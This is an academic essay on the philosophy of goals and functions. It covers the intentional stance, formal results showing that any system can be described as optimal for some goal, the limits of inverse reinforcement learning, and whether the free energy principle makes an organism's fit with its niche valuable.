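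A goal can be a real pattern in the same sense, if it summarises behaviour that would otherwise take far longer to describe. Dennett also considers a lectern that supposedly stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the world. The goal predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly but adds nothing, because we already knew that lecterns stay put.

Dennett thinks people choose whether to use the intentional stance, but their choice doesn't determine whether it works. He is less firmly a realist than this suggests, because he allows that two observers could find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own errors. He also allows that there might be no deeper fact about which pattern gives the person's real beliefs.

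### Winning's dilemma

Cummins relied on explanatory interest to exclude making noise from the heart's functions, and Winning thinks that any such appeal faces a dilemma. If what counts as interesting depends only on investigators' states of mind, their judgements are assumed rather than explained. A biologist who wondered whether the mouse's ears malfunctioned when they missed the silent hawk would learn from the theory only what biologists happen to care about. If interest isn't merely subjective, its defenders have to say what the standard is. They also have to show how to use it to choose between descriptions at different levels of detail, such as detecting hawks and detecting sounds.

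Cummins's criteria are a reasonable attempt at an objective standard, since they compare a system's abilities with those of its parts and don't mention anyone's tastes. But they don't help us choose between "detecting hawks" and "detecting sounds" in the mouse example, because each could appear in an equally elaborate explanation of how mice escape. They also don't exclude tumours, because cancers spread through the organised activity of many simpler processes. The criteria measure how much an explanation achieves once someone has chosen what to explain.

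Craver could accept that interest is subjective and deny that this is a problem. He wants to describe how scientists use functions, and thinks there is no further fact about which behaviour they ought to care about. Weber instead avoids the dilemma by leaving interests out of his truth conditions. On his view, the mouse's ears can have several functions at once, each relative to a goal state, so he can't say whether the ears malfunctioned without specifying a goal state. Winning thinks a theory of function should give an answer that isn't relative in this way, so he looks for the standard inside the organism.

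### Hearts before anyone took an interest

Winning quotes a simpler objection from the philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, who argued in 1987 that biological structures would have had their functions even if we had never existed to take an interest in them. Dinosaurs' hearts pumped blood long before anyone existed to explain or value it. Bigelow and Pargetter added that some effects interest us without being functions, as heart sounds interest doctors, and that some functions don't interest us at all.

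Searle could say that we apply our present values to ancient hearts, much as we might call a prehistoric flood a disaster. That would imply that if we had valued noise instead, dinosaurs' hearts would have been for thumping, which Bigelow and Pargetter find unbelievable. Cummins has an easier reply if an explanation can exist without anyone having thought of it. A dinosaur's structure already made some explanations of its circulation correct and others incorrect.

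Weber can agree that functions are older than people and that many will never interest anyone. He has more trouble with heart sounds, because he has to accept that thumping has a function with respect to diagnosis. Bigelow and Pargetter's theory avoids this by tying functions to an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. But they can't support that choice by pointing out that functions are older than people. A tumour spreading in a dinosaur could have hastened the animal's death millions of years before anyone studied cancer, and its relation to death would be just as independent of observers as the heart's relation to survival.

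### Practice and metaphysics

Nahas and Sachs argue that philosophers often disagree about purposes because they want different things from a theory. Biologists need concepts they can test and use in research. A model can meet that need while simplifying or distorting the facts, and different models may suit different experiments. Someone asking whether purposes are part of nature may want a single true account, even if it is useless in a laboratory. A theory that meets one of these standards may not meet the other. The Mercator map, for example, is useful but makes Greenland look about as large as Africa.

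They apply this to a model that measures how strongly a system moves toward a goal and treats a bacterium and a heat-seeking missile alike. The model may help biologists, but its success wouldn't show that an organism's own goals are no different from those engineers give a missile. Conversely, García-Valdecasas requires a purpose to benefit someone or something. This requirement may matter to a general theory of nature but not to a biologist who only wants to know how an organism regulates its blood sugar.

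The distinction explains part of the disagreement between Craver and Winning. Craver's evidence comes mainly from how neuroscientists identify neurotransmitters and mechanisms, whereas Winning says he is asking what functions are, not how people discover or test them. Neuroscientists may well choose functions according to their interests even if organisms have standards of their own. A cancer researcher, for example, can describe what an oncogene does in a tumour without first settling whether organisms have such standards.

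But Craver also says that the world's causal structure contains no goals, which does conflict with Winning's claim. Separating the two questions won't reconcile Weber and Searle either, because both are asking what exists. Weber has the better argument, since a mammal's survival depends on its heart whether or not anyone wants the mammal to survive.

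## Can every system be described as optimal for some goal?

Weber's analysis allows a heart to have many functions, each relative to a different goal state. Whole systems can likewise be assigned many goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that an observer can consistently treat any system, not just an animal or a well-designed robot, as if it were pursuing some goal as well as possible, although the goal may be trivial.

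McGregor and colleagues offer only an as-if description. They leave open whether a thermostat is an agent, which philosophers dispute, and ask in what sense even a thermostat behaves like one.

### A goal and a world to pursue it in

They imagine a theorist studying a system that receives inputs and performs actions, one step at a time. The system's policy gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. The theorist knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations it has never met, which is more than any real experiment could reveal.

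The theorist then describes a world that the system could be taken to believe it is in. This attributed environment responds to the system's actions by sending it inputs. At each step it also produces a signal that says whether success has occurred, which the system never receives. If S(π, ε) is the chance that policy π achieves at least one success in the attributed environment ε, then π is optimal for ε when

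S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′

This has the same form as the incubator example, with policies as the options and the chance of success as the objective. Because the system's real surroundings play no part, a policy can be optimal for an attributed environment that is nothing like the one where the system operates.

With so much freedom, it is easy to find an interpretation that makes any system optimal. Suppose success never occurs, whatever the system does. Every policy then has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. A thermostat, a stone and a machine that tosses coins all count as optimal on this interpretation. The description is consistent but useless for prediction, because any other behaviour would fit it equally well.

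### Making one behaviour the only best one

A goal predicts what a system will do only if one behaviour serves it better than all the others. McGregor and colleagues therefore also asked which policies are the *only* optimal policy for some attributed environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that these are exactly the deterministic policies, which always produce the same action after the same history. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible.

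A device has two buttons, 0 and 1, and always presses 0. The theorist attributes to it a world in which each step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as the device has pressed only 0 so far. If it presses 1, that step still has a 3/4 chance, but success is impossible from the next step on. The actual device fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Every other device has some chance of never succeeding.

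| Device | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Always presses 0 | 1 |
| Presses 1 on the first step | 3/4 |
| First presses 1 on the second step | 15/16 |
| First presses 1 on the third step | 63/64 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 6/7 |

The last figure comes from an equation. Let *f* be the coin-tosser's chance of never succeeding. To fail, it must first miss the 3/4 chance of success, then either press 1, or press 0, return to the same position and fail from there. So *f* = ¼(½ + ½*f*), which gives *f* = 1/7.

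Any chance strictly between 0 and 1 would work as well as 3/4. For a device with sensors, the attributed world also sends it every possible input at random. A rival that differs only in its response to one rare input will then sometimes respond wrongly and lose its chance. The same method works for a chess program and for a broken copy of it that always resigns on the ninth move.

It does not work for a coin-tosser, whose behaviour is a mixture of fixed sequences of presses. Its chance of success is the weighted average of the chances of those sequences. At least one sequence must do as well as the average, so a coin-tosser can be optimal but never the only optimal system.

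McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Looking for behaviour that is optimal for something can't detect agents, because a broken machine passes that test as easily as an animal does. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that explaining a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does would teach anyone much. The theorist has to know the behaviour before writing down the goal, so the goal can't explain it. Biologists avoid this problem when they choose a currency on independent grounds. The honeybee model was informative because its predictions could have been wrong, as those of the full-crop models were.

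### Probably in X, acting as if in Y

Different combinations of goals and beliefs can also produce the same behaviour. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first step and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. In X, action A brings a second success, while in Y the system needs action B to succeed at all. Its sensors can't distinguish X from Y, and it never learns whether it has succeeded.

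Assume that the right action always works. The chances of at least one success are then:

- with action A, 0.9 + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9
- with action B, 0.9 + (0.1 × 1) = 1

The optimal system chooses B, although it is nine times as likely to be in X, because action A could help only if the system had already succeeded, and a second success adds no value. A stranded hiker who has probably got a distress call through, but can't be sure, has the same reason to do whatever would help if the call had failed.

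An observer who sees the system choose B can describe it in two ways that fit its behaviour equally well. The observer can say that the system is certain it is in Y and wants to succeed from now on, or that it thinks it is probably in X but cares only about succeeding once. The first description requires the system to update its beliefs as if it had learned that it failed, which McGregor and colleagues call "value-laden filtering". They prove that if a policy is optimal for an attributed environment, then what remains of the policy after any step is optimal for that environment updated in this way. They also prove that the theorist can always rewrite the attributed environment so that success happens at most once, and that ordinary updating then works too.

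Economists face a similar difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that choices reveal what someone prefers only if we already know what they believe. A man who doesn't know he is allergic to cherries might choose cherry pie, and an observer who assumes he knows would conclude that he wants to be ill. We can't infer his beliefs from his choices first, because that requires knowing what he wants.

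Even a thermostat that keeps a room at 28°C can be described as wanting the room to be as far from 28°C as possible and believing that the heater is a cooler. Below 28°C, it would switch the heater on to make the room colder. Above 28°C, it would leave the heater off to avoid bringing the temperature back down. It would therefore operate the switch exactly as if it wanted the room at 28°C and knew that the heater produced heat.

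### Fixing the environment

The obvious remedy is to assume that the system knows what its heater does. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually make a similar assumption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and a program learns behaviour that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to write the reward function by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a handwritten reward function for driving would need an exhaustive list of things like stopping at red lights and avoiding pedestrians, each weighted by importance.

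Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out to describe every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since no behaviour can then do better than any other. The same is true in the hopeless world, but here the environment is real and only the reward is empty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the paper, lists this as one of two problems that Ng and Russell raised. To address it, they looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but not a reward for doing exactly what the agent did.

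Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. But evidence from different environments can narrow the set of possible rewards. Cao and colleagues studied agents that choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions in a known way. For these agents, observers can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. The researchers who tested plankton with artificial light used similar reasoning. By changing the light separately from the time of day, they could tell which of the two the animals were following.

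The remaining ambiguity can be harmless, since rescaling a reward function, like rescaling the car owner's utilities, leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. But the method relies a good deal on the theorist's assumptions that the agent understands its surroundings and chooses well, or at least errs in a known way. The system's behaviour in each environment can show that a proposed reward is wrong only if those assumptions are right.

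### Does she want to win, or is she bad at losing?

People don't always choose well, and their errors are often systematic. Someone who keeps missing deadlines may dislike finishing work or may just be bad at planning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. A pair (*p*, R) fits the observed policy π if *p*(R) = π.

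They prove that for any policy and any reward there is a planner that makes them fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. An excellent chess player's moves therefore fit all of these descriptions:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Winning | Chooses the best moves for getting the reward |
| Losing | Chooses the worst moves for getting the reward |
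| Making exactly the moves she makes | Takes whatever is rewarded immediately |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward |

Watching her play more games won't help, since every row predicts the same move in every position. An assistant serving her can't avoid the risk of a large shortfall by being cautious, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits her behaviour.

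Scientists' usual preference for the simplest hypothesis gives little reason to reject the last three rows of the table, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program for the ordinary account of the player can generate her moves, and a few more lines turn those moves into "she is rewarded for making exactly these moves" or "she makes these moves whatever the reward". So these empty accounts can never be much longer than the shortest account that fits. Reversing the reward and the planner together also takes only a few lines, so the account on which she wants to lose is about as short as the one on which she wants to win.

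Program length depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the ordinary account has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a short program in any reasonable language can express the few operations they use. They also argue that the account we would find sensible is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details. The point about reversal doesn't depend on this part of the argument, which is a conjecture and is more convincing for human beings than for a chess program.

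People still judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think observation alone can't supply these assumptions. The assumptions also vary somewhat, since a comparison of Americans and Indians found systematic differences in how the two groups explained the same behaviour. On this account, the theorist has to supply a prior view of what a sensible agent would want as well as choose the question, because without that view the behaviour doesn't favour any goal over another.

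A critic could answer that we can observe more than behaviour. In the young zebra finch, certain neurons were more active when his song came closer to his father's. That activity gives us evidence about what the bird is trying to do that a record of his songs alone would not.

### Checking the machinery

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take internal workings into account. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a problem in which an agent must act without seeing everything that matters. They consider a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its next action. An interpretation assigns to each internal state a belief about something hidden in the world, and assigns a goal to the whole machine. It is consistent if it meets two conditions:

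- Whenever an input changes the internal state, the assigned belief changes as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, requires.
- In each internal state, the machine does what is best for the assigned goal, given the assigned belief.

They illustrate the test with a decision problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden thing is in condition 1 and not condition 2. The machine performs its first action if the number is below 0.1188 and its second action otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the machine performs the second action. In the attributed world, the hidden thing then has a 45% chance of being in condition 1. A certain signal follows 90% of the time in condition 1 and 40% of the time in condition 2. If the signal arrives, Bayes' theorem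 gives a new probability of

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

The machine's own rule also changes its number from 0.5 to 0.648. If the rule had changed the number to 0.7, this interpretation would have failed, even though the machine's next action would have been the same.

So an interpretation can fail because of what happens inside the machine, which couldn't happen if the theorist considered only behaviour. But the test checks the beliefs for consistency, not truth. Biehl and Virgo stress that the result doesn't depend on the machine's actual environment. A machine with no outputs can pass the belief part of the test even if the theorist interprets it as influencing the world.

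The test also doesn't rule out empty goals. For any deterministic machine, the theorist can define the hidden state as an exact copy of the machine's internal state that changes in the same way with every input. The machine's internal state then always matches the hidden state, and the theorist can reward whatever action the machine takes there, so both conditions hold. The test can refute a particular interpretation, but the theorist still has to propose one worth testing.

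### Limited memory

So far, a policy has counted as optimal only if no possible policy does better. Real systems have limited memory and computing power, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that these limits may help to explain why some attributions are more natural than others. They adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who needs the second of several identical motorway exits but can't remember whether any have gone by. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who always continues never leaves. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = ½. The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

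A random policy can therefore be uniquely optimal when it is compared with only a limited set of policies. A drawback of this interpretation is that the absent-minded driver tosses the coin again after passing one exit, whereas a driver who updated the attributed beliefs would be certain to take the next one.

The size of a system's memory is a measurable fact about the system, but the theorist decides which of the system's features to treat as limits. That choice needs the same control as the choice to add a hawk to a failed foraging model. If the theorist treats every feature of a device as a limit, the device could only have done what it did, and it is optimal because it had no alternatives. Even limits the system really has don't exclude empty goals. For example, among devices with no memory, the one that always presses 0 is still the single best device for a world where pressing 1 is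 punished.

### Better predictions

Dennett's idea of a real pattern suggests another condition, that attributing a goal to a system should let us predict its behaviour from a shorter description than a physical one. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks this part of his view. Suppose a controller's action depends on whether the room was warm or cold at each of the last ten steps. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such histories, so listing its response to each one takes 1,024 bits. If the controller keeps the room near 28°C, stating that goal and a few facts about the heater may take far fewer. A description of the world that punishes every deviation is no shorter than the list, because it has to contain the whole list.

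Armstrong and Mindermann's argument limits what a short description can show. Anyone who has the short description can use it to generate the list, then add that the controller is rewarded for following the list. A rule that mentions no goal, such as "heat when the room is below 28°C", is also short. So a short description shows that the behaviour has a pattern, but not that the pattern is a goal.

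Prediction is more useful when the theorist has seen only part of the behaviour, as is always the case for real observers. A goal of doing exactly what the system has done so far doesn't predict what it will do in a new situation. The hypothesis that Dennett's share buyer wants the shares predicts that she will write a letter if the telephone is out of order. If she does, we have learned something from the hypothesis that we couldn't have learned from a list of her past movements. The reversed description, that she wants to avoid owning the shares and is perfectly bad at it, also predicts the letter. Successful predictions therefore can't distinguish the two descriptions, and most people reject the second because of what they already assume about buyers.

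Whether the prediction comes true depends on the system, but the theorist decides which physical description to compare the prediction with, how much error to tolerate and how much calculation is too much.

### Returning to a target

The AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a more physical criterion in 2020. On his definition, an optimising system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. The definition doesn't refer to beliefs or require a boundary between an agent and its environment, so the thermostat, the heater and the room can count as one system. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls to 24°C, it climbs back to 28°C once the window is shut.

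This criterion deals well with the device that always presses 0. Its behaviour was uniquely optimal in the attributed world because a single wrong press there ruined everything. If someone forced the device to press 1, it could not recover. Flint's definition requires the opposite, that a system can still succeed after interference.

But the definition seems to describe any attractor, the mathematical term for a set of states toward which a system tends from nearby. It covers the marble in its bowl and the reheated cup of coffee that caused problems for feedback theories of goals. Flint accepts this and counts a ball in a valley as a simple optimising system. In his view, more impressive systems differ from the ball in degree, depending partly on how wide a range of disturbances they can overcome.

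Systems also differ in how easily their target can change while the rest of the mechanism stays the same. Turning the thermostat's dial from 28 to 21 makes the same sensor and heater hold the room at 21°C. Making the coffee settle at 21°C would require cooling the room itself. This difference separates the thermostat from the coffee better than robustness does, since the coffee also returns to room temperature after almost any change in its own temperature. But a person turns the dial, so being easy to adjust does little to show that the target is the thermostat's own.

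The theorist still chooses the system's boundary, which configurations count as the target and which disturbances to try. The target has to be small compared with the range of starting points, because a target that included every possible configuration would make anything an optimising system. Even a small target is hard to state for *E. coli* in a temperature gradient, because the temperature at which the cells gathered changed with the steepness of the gradient. Once the theorist has made these choices, though, the system may or may not return to the target, and an experiment can establish which.

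That fact doesn't make the target good for the system. The reflexes that hold a patient's blood pressure too high satisfy Flint's definition as well as a healthy person's reflexes do, but they harm the patient.

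## Does the free energy principle make a system's fit with its niche valuable?

Flint let the theorist choose which configurations count as a system's target. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle offers a way to identify the target from the states the system itself usually occupies instead. A fish is usually in water, so it "expects" to be in water, and on Friston's account it also values being there. If he is right, one quantity measures both fit and value.

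In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) use free energy to measure how well an agent fits its niche. By fit they mean how well the agent copes with its surroundings, not how many offspring it leaves.

### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of a sensory state *o*, measured in nats, is −ln P(*o*), where P(*o*) is the state's probability under some model. This differs from the feeling of surprise. *The Problems with Prediction* repeats an example from the philosopher Andy Clark, in which a magician smuggles an elephant onto the stage. The audience may be astonished, but the surprise is low because such things are likely in a magic show.

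In an invented example, a healthy dog's leg is in one of three states.

| State of the leg | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Free of pain | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Sore | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Severely painful | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The dog's average surprise is about 0.36 nats. It would be higher if the dog divided its time more evenly among the three states, so an animal with low average surprise spends most of its time in a few states.

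An animal usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up the probabilities of everything that could have caused the sensation. Free energy is a quantity it could calculate, and it is never lower than the surprise:

free energy = surprise + error in the animal's beliefs about the cause

The error term, which is never negative, measures how far those beliefs are from the ones Bayes' theorem would give. Suppose the dog's leg is sore. In the dog's model, soreness from a thorn has a probability of 0.06 and soreness from an inflamed joint 0.03, so the total probability of soreness is 0.09. If the dog is certain that the joint is inflamed, its free energy is −ln 0.03, or 3.51 nats. If it gives the thorn a probability of two-thirds and the joint one-third, as Bayes' theorem requires, the error is zero and free energy falls to −ln 0.09, or 2.41 nats.

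No change of belief can lower it further. To do better, the dog has to change what it feels, perhaps by pulling out the thorn, which would bring its surprise down to 0.11. Friston calls this combination of revising beliefs and acting on the world "active inference".

### Preferences written as expectations

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually use the reward function to work out the value of each state, which is the total reward the machine can expect from that state onward. The machine then moves toward states of higher value. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* notes that finding these values is difficult and usually requires working backwards from the goal or approximating them.

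In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) object that the approach is circular, because it defines optimal behaviour as behaviour that maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They propose instead that value is surprise with the sign reversed. For the healthy dog, being free of pain would have a value of −0.11 and being sore −2.41.

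They produce goal-directed behaviour without rewards by putting the goal into the agent's beliefs. For any optimal policy, they give the agent a prior belief that the world will pass from state to state exactly as it would under that policy. If the agent then chooses whatever action makes its next observation most probable, it will do what the optimal policy would have done.

Friston and colleagues illustrate a version of this with a standard problem in which a car has to park partway up a hillside. Its engine is too weak to climb there from the valley floor, so it must first go up the opposite slope to gain speed. They give the agent a prior belief that it will end up stationary at the parking place, rather than a reward for parking, and the agent infers which actions would get it there.

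Utilities can become prior beliefs in a similar way. The person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water has utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for them. If the probability of each drink is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The surprises are then 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, so each one-point drop in utility adds one nat of surprise. But she has this "expectation" of tea even when she knows there is only water in the house, so it restates her preference rather than predicting what she will drink.

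Bruineberg and colleagues describe a man standing under a shower that is too hot. His sensations leave little doubt about the temperature, so if he were only trying to explain them, he would have no need to act. He reaches for the tap because his model assigns a low probability to being under a scalding shower. They compare such an agent to a "crooked scientist" who changes the world until it fits his theory.

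Prior beliefs can also specify behaviour that no value function over states can. Walking and handwriting repeat cycles of movement. If every step of a cycle led to a state of higher value, the starting position would have to be more valuable at the end of the cycle than at the beginning. A belief about the whole cycle avoids this contradiction, which gives Friston's approach an advantage in robotics.

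The free energy principle is less successful at explaining what value is. Friston and colleagues cite a theorem that any sensible decision rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and costs. They accept that several combinations can produce the same decisions, much as several attributed goals can. They remove the ambiguity by expressing the costs as prior beliefs. An economist could instead express the prior beliefs as costs, at least for behaviour that a value function can describe, and the agent would behave the same way.

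### When illness is the usual state

If prior beliefs serve as preferences, something has to determine which beliefs an agent has. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) say that an agent doesn't have to learn what is surprising, because this is part of what defines it. Their definition starts from the probabilities of finding an agent in various states. They assume that the probability of a state equals the share of time an individual spends in it over the long run. Agents then seek out "the (valuable) states they expect to encounter".

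Suppose the dog develops arthritis. Its leg is now sore 90% of the time, free of pain 9% of the time and severely painful 1% of the time. Soreness has a surprise of 0.11, and being free of pain has a surprise of 2.41. If value is surprise with the sign reversed, the damaged state has become more valuable than the healthy one, and a vet who cures the dog moves it into a worse state. Almost nobody would accept this conclusion, and the dog's whimpering is evidence that it, too, prefers being free of pain.

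A defender can point out that Friston and Ao's probabilities describe countless copies of an agent, so the relevant figures might be those for dogs in general, which would leave the surprise of soreness at 2.41. But someone has to decide whether the copies are dogs, old dogs or old dogs with arthritis, and that choice changes what is valuable for this dog. Even if we settle on dogs in general, being diseased could be the expected state, as it would be if a parasite infected nine-tenths of all dogs.

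Friston and Ao also say that an agent that leaves its usual range of states becomes something else, "usually a dead agent". But a dog with arthritis can live for years. If arthritis turned the dog into a different agent, a cure would replace that agent rather than help it.

The best reply is that the dog's prior preferences stay the same when its health changes. Friston and colleagues suggest that slower processes shape prior beliefs, and that natural selection may be a form of model selection. A dog whose ancestors did better without sore legs would keep "expecting" to be free of pain, however long its own leg had hurt.

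This affects what the dog does. In active inference, an agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms. *Risk* measures how far the agent's predicted outcomes are from its preferred ones. *Ambiguity* measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. Suppose that if the dog carries on as usual, it will be free of pain 9% of the time, sore 90% and in severe pain 1%. If it rests on a soft bed, the figures are 50%, 49% and 1%. Ambiguity is the same either way, so the dog's choice depends only on risk.

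| Source of the dog's preferences | Risk of carrying on | Risk of resting |
|---|---|---|
| The life of a healthy dog | 1.87 | 0.54 |
| This dog's life since it fell ill | 0 | 0.56 |

The dog rests if we give it a healthy dog's preferences, but carries on if we take the preferences from its own recent life. Both rows use the same formula, so we can't use the formula to tell which outcome is good for the dog. The first row gives the sensible answer because it includes a preference for being free of pain. But then the value comes from that preference, as the strict preference view holds, and how often the dog is in a state no longer matters. Preferences based on selection might not be good for the dog either, as the human taste for cheeseburgers shows.

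Good things that are rare pose the opposite problem. A salmon spends very little of its life spawning, so if an activity's probability is the share of time spent on it, spawning is one of the most surprising things a salmon does. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the worry that if predictions replace desires, we can no longer distinguish what is probable for an agent from what is valuable for it. We need that distinction to explain why agents pursue unlikely or uncertain outcomes.

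Bruineberg and colleagues move from what is usual to what is good in their account of body temperature. They first make the descriptive claim that well-adapted agents are usually in their characteristic states, then what they call a normative claim, that being in such states is enough for an agent to be well adapted. We expect a person's temperature to be about 37°C, and a reading of 29 or 41 would be surprising and a sign of danger. The example is convincing because, as they say, the body performs best at around 37°C, which is a fact about physiology that we couldn't learn just by counting how often people are at that temperature.

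### Adapting to each other

Bruineberg and colleagues also simulated an agent and its niche changing together. They had in mind the paths people wear across a park by cutting the same corner. In long grass, each walker makes the route a little easier for the next.

Their simulated agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid, starting in one corner and trying to reach another. Some squares are open and others closed. The agent prefers not to step on closed squares, but it can see only the square it is on and plans only one move ahead. Each trial lasts sixteen moves.

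The agent learns by counting how often it has found each square open or closed, and it begins with some imaginary observations already in the count. The fewer it begins with, the faster it learns. If it starts with an eighth of an observation each for open and closed, a single closed result raises its estimate that the square is closed to 1.125/1.25, or 90%. If it starts with two each, the same result raises the estimate only to 3/5, or 60%.

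The ground follows a similar rule. Each visit to a square adds one to its "open" count, which makes the square more likely to be open next time. The higher a square's starting counts, the less each visit changes it. The agent doesn't know that it is altering the ground.

| | Ground that hardly changes | Ground that changes easily |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | Finds the open route and keeps to it | Finds the same route, but also opens shortcuts that it doesn't use |
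| Slow learner | Never gets a clear shortcut | Wears a new path straight toward the target |

In the top right case, the agent has already concluded that certain squares are closed, so it never returns to find that its own steps have opened them. The slow learner on soft ground keeps taking the direct route until the closed squares open.

Over 32 trials, the quick learner on hard ground had the lowest free energy of the four. The quick learner on soft ground was always mildly surprised, because it kept changing the world it was trying to predict. The slow learner remained mildly surprised on hard ground, but on soft ground its free energy gradually fell. Changing the niche can therefore improve an agent's fit, as Bruineberg and colleagues claim, but in this simulation the agent with the best fit was in a niche that barely changed.

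Free energy here measures how well the agent's model accounts for what the agent observes, so the fit that improves is the agent's. Bruineberg and colleagues describe the environment as "merely reactive". *Extended active inference* also gives the niche its own free energy, based on how surprising the organism's actions are for the niche. By that measure a well-worn path comes to fit its walkers too, but the path is no better off. The case is different if the niche contains other animals. *A variational approach to niche construction* models an agent and its niche as two simulated songbirds that synchronize as they hear each other sing, and if they were real birds, either might gain or lose.

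Even then, a better joint fit might not be good for everyone. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that a stubborn agent could persist until more flexible agents adapted to it. Everyone might then become easier to predict, but the flexible agents would have made all the concessions, like the woman who stopped wanting an education after others denied her one.

The simulation couldn't show that a good fit creates value, because Bruineberg and colleagues wrote the agent's preferences into its model at the start and kept them fixed. Those preferences were to reach the far corner and avoid closed squares.

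### A description or an explanation?

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is the "dark room" problem. If animals act only to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there until they starve. Friston's supporters answer that surprise depends on the animal's model. Humans don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, so the room would surprise them. Bruineberg and colleagues remark that a bat might expect to.

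This reply deals with the dark room, but it makes the principle hard to test. If an animal explores, we can say that it expected to explore, and if it hides, that it expected to hide. We need independent evidence that the animal has the expectation, just as we would need independent evidence of a hawk before adding one to a failed foraging model. *The Problems with Prediction* discusses the related charge that the principle becomes trivial when it covers all living things.

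The philosopher Daniel Williams argues that the principle's supporters conflate two claims. The descriptive claim is that any system that keeps its organisation can be described as if it were minimising free energy. This may well be true of everything that lasts, but it doesn't explain how brains in particular work. The explanatory claim is that systems keep themselves going *by* minimising free energy. This would explain a great deal about brains, but it need not be true, since a system might survive in some other way.

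Neither claim makes fit valuable. Redescribing the arthritic dog's usual state as one of low surprise adds no fact about the dog, so it can't make a bad state good. If the explanatory claim were true of dogs, researchers might find something in a dog's brain that works as a prior preference for being free of pain. That discovery would be important evidence about what the dog prefers, but we would still have to ask whether things are good because they are preferred.

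Defenders can reply that nobody should expect a general principle to make predictions by itself. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action, which physicists use to derive an object's motion once they have described the object. On this view, the free energy principle supplies a method for building specific models of the brain, and experiments test those models. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a research tool. It also means that any evidence about what an animal values has to come from the specific models.

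### The pendulum and the power grid

The table for the healthy dog could also describe a pendulum in a draughty room. The pendulum hangs almost straight down 90% of the time, sways slightly 9% of the time and swings widely 1% of the time, so its three states have the same surprise values as the dog's. After a gust disturbs it, it returns to hanging almost straight down, its least surprising state.

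Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that this leaves Friston's supporters with a dilemma. They can say that attributing goals to dogs, as well as to pendulums, is only a useful way of talking, or they can say that pendulums really do have purposes, which she calls "mathematically-motivated animism". Neither option would satisfy the enactive philosophers.

Nave traces the problem to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who thought that any machine settling into equilibrium was making a selection, and that more interesting cases differed only in scale. She tests this idea on the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors and tries to keep the grid's power lines at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and weather, and can call up reserves in advance, such as the water stored behind a hydroelectric plant in Wales. It even depends on its own success,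 because its backup generators would eventually run out of fuel in a long blackout.

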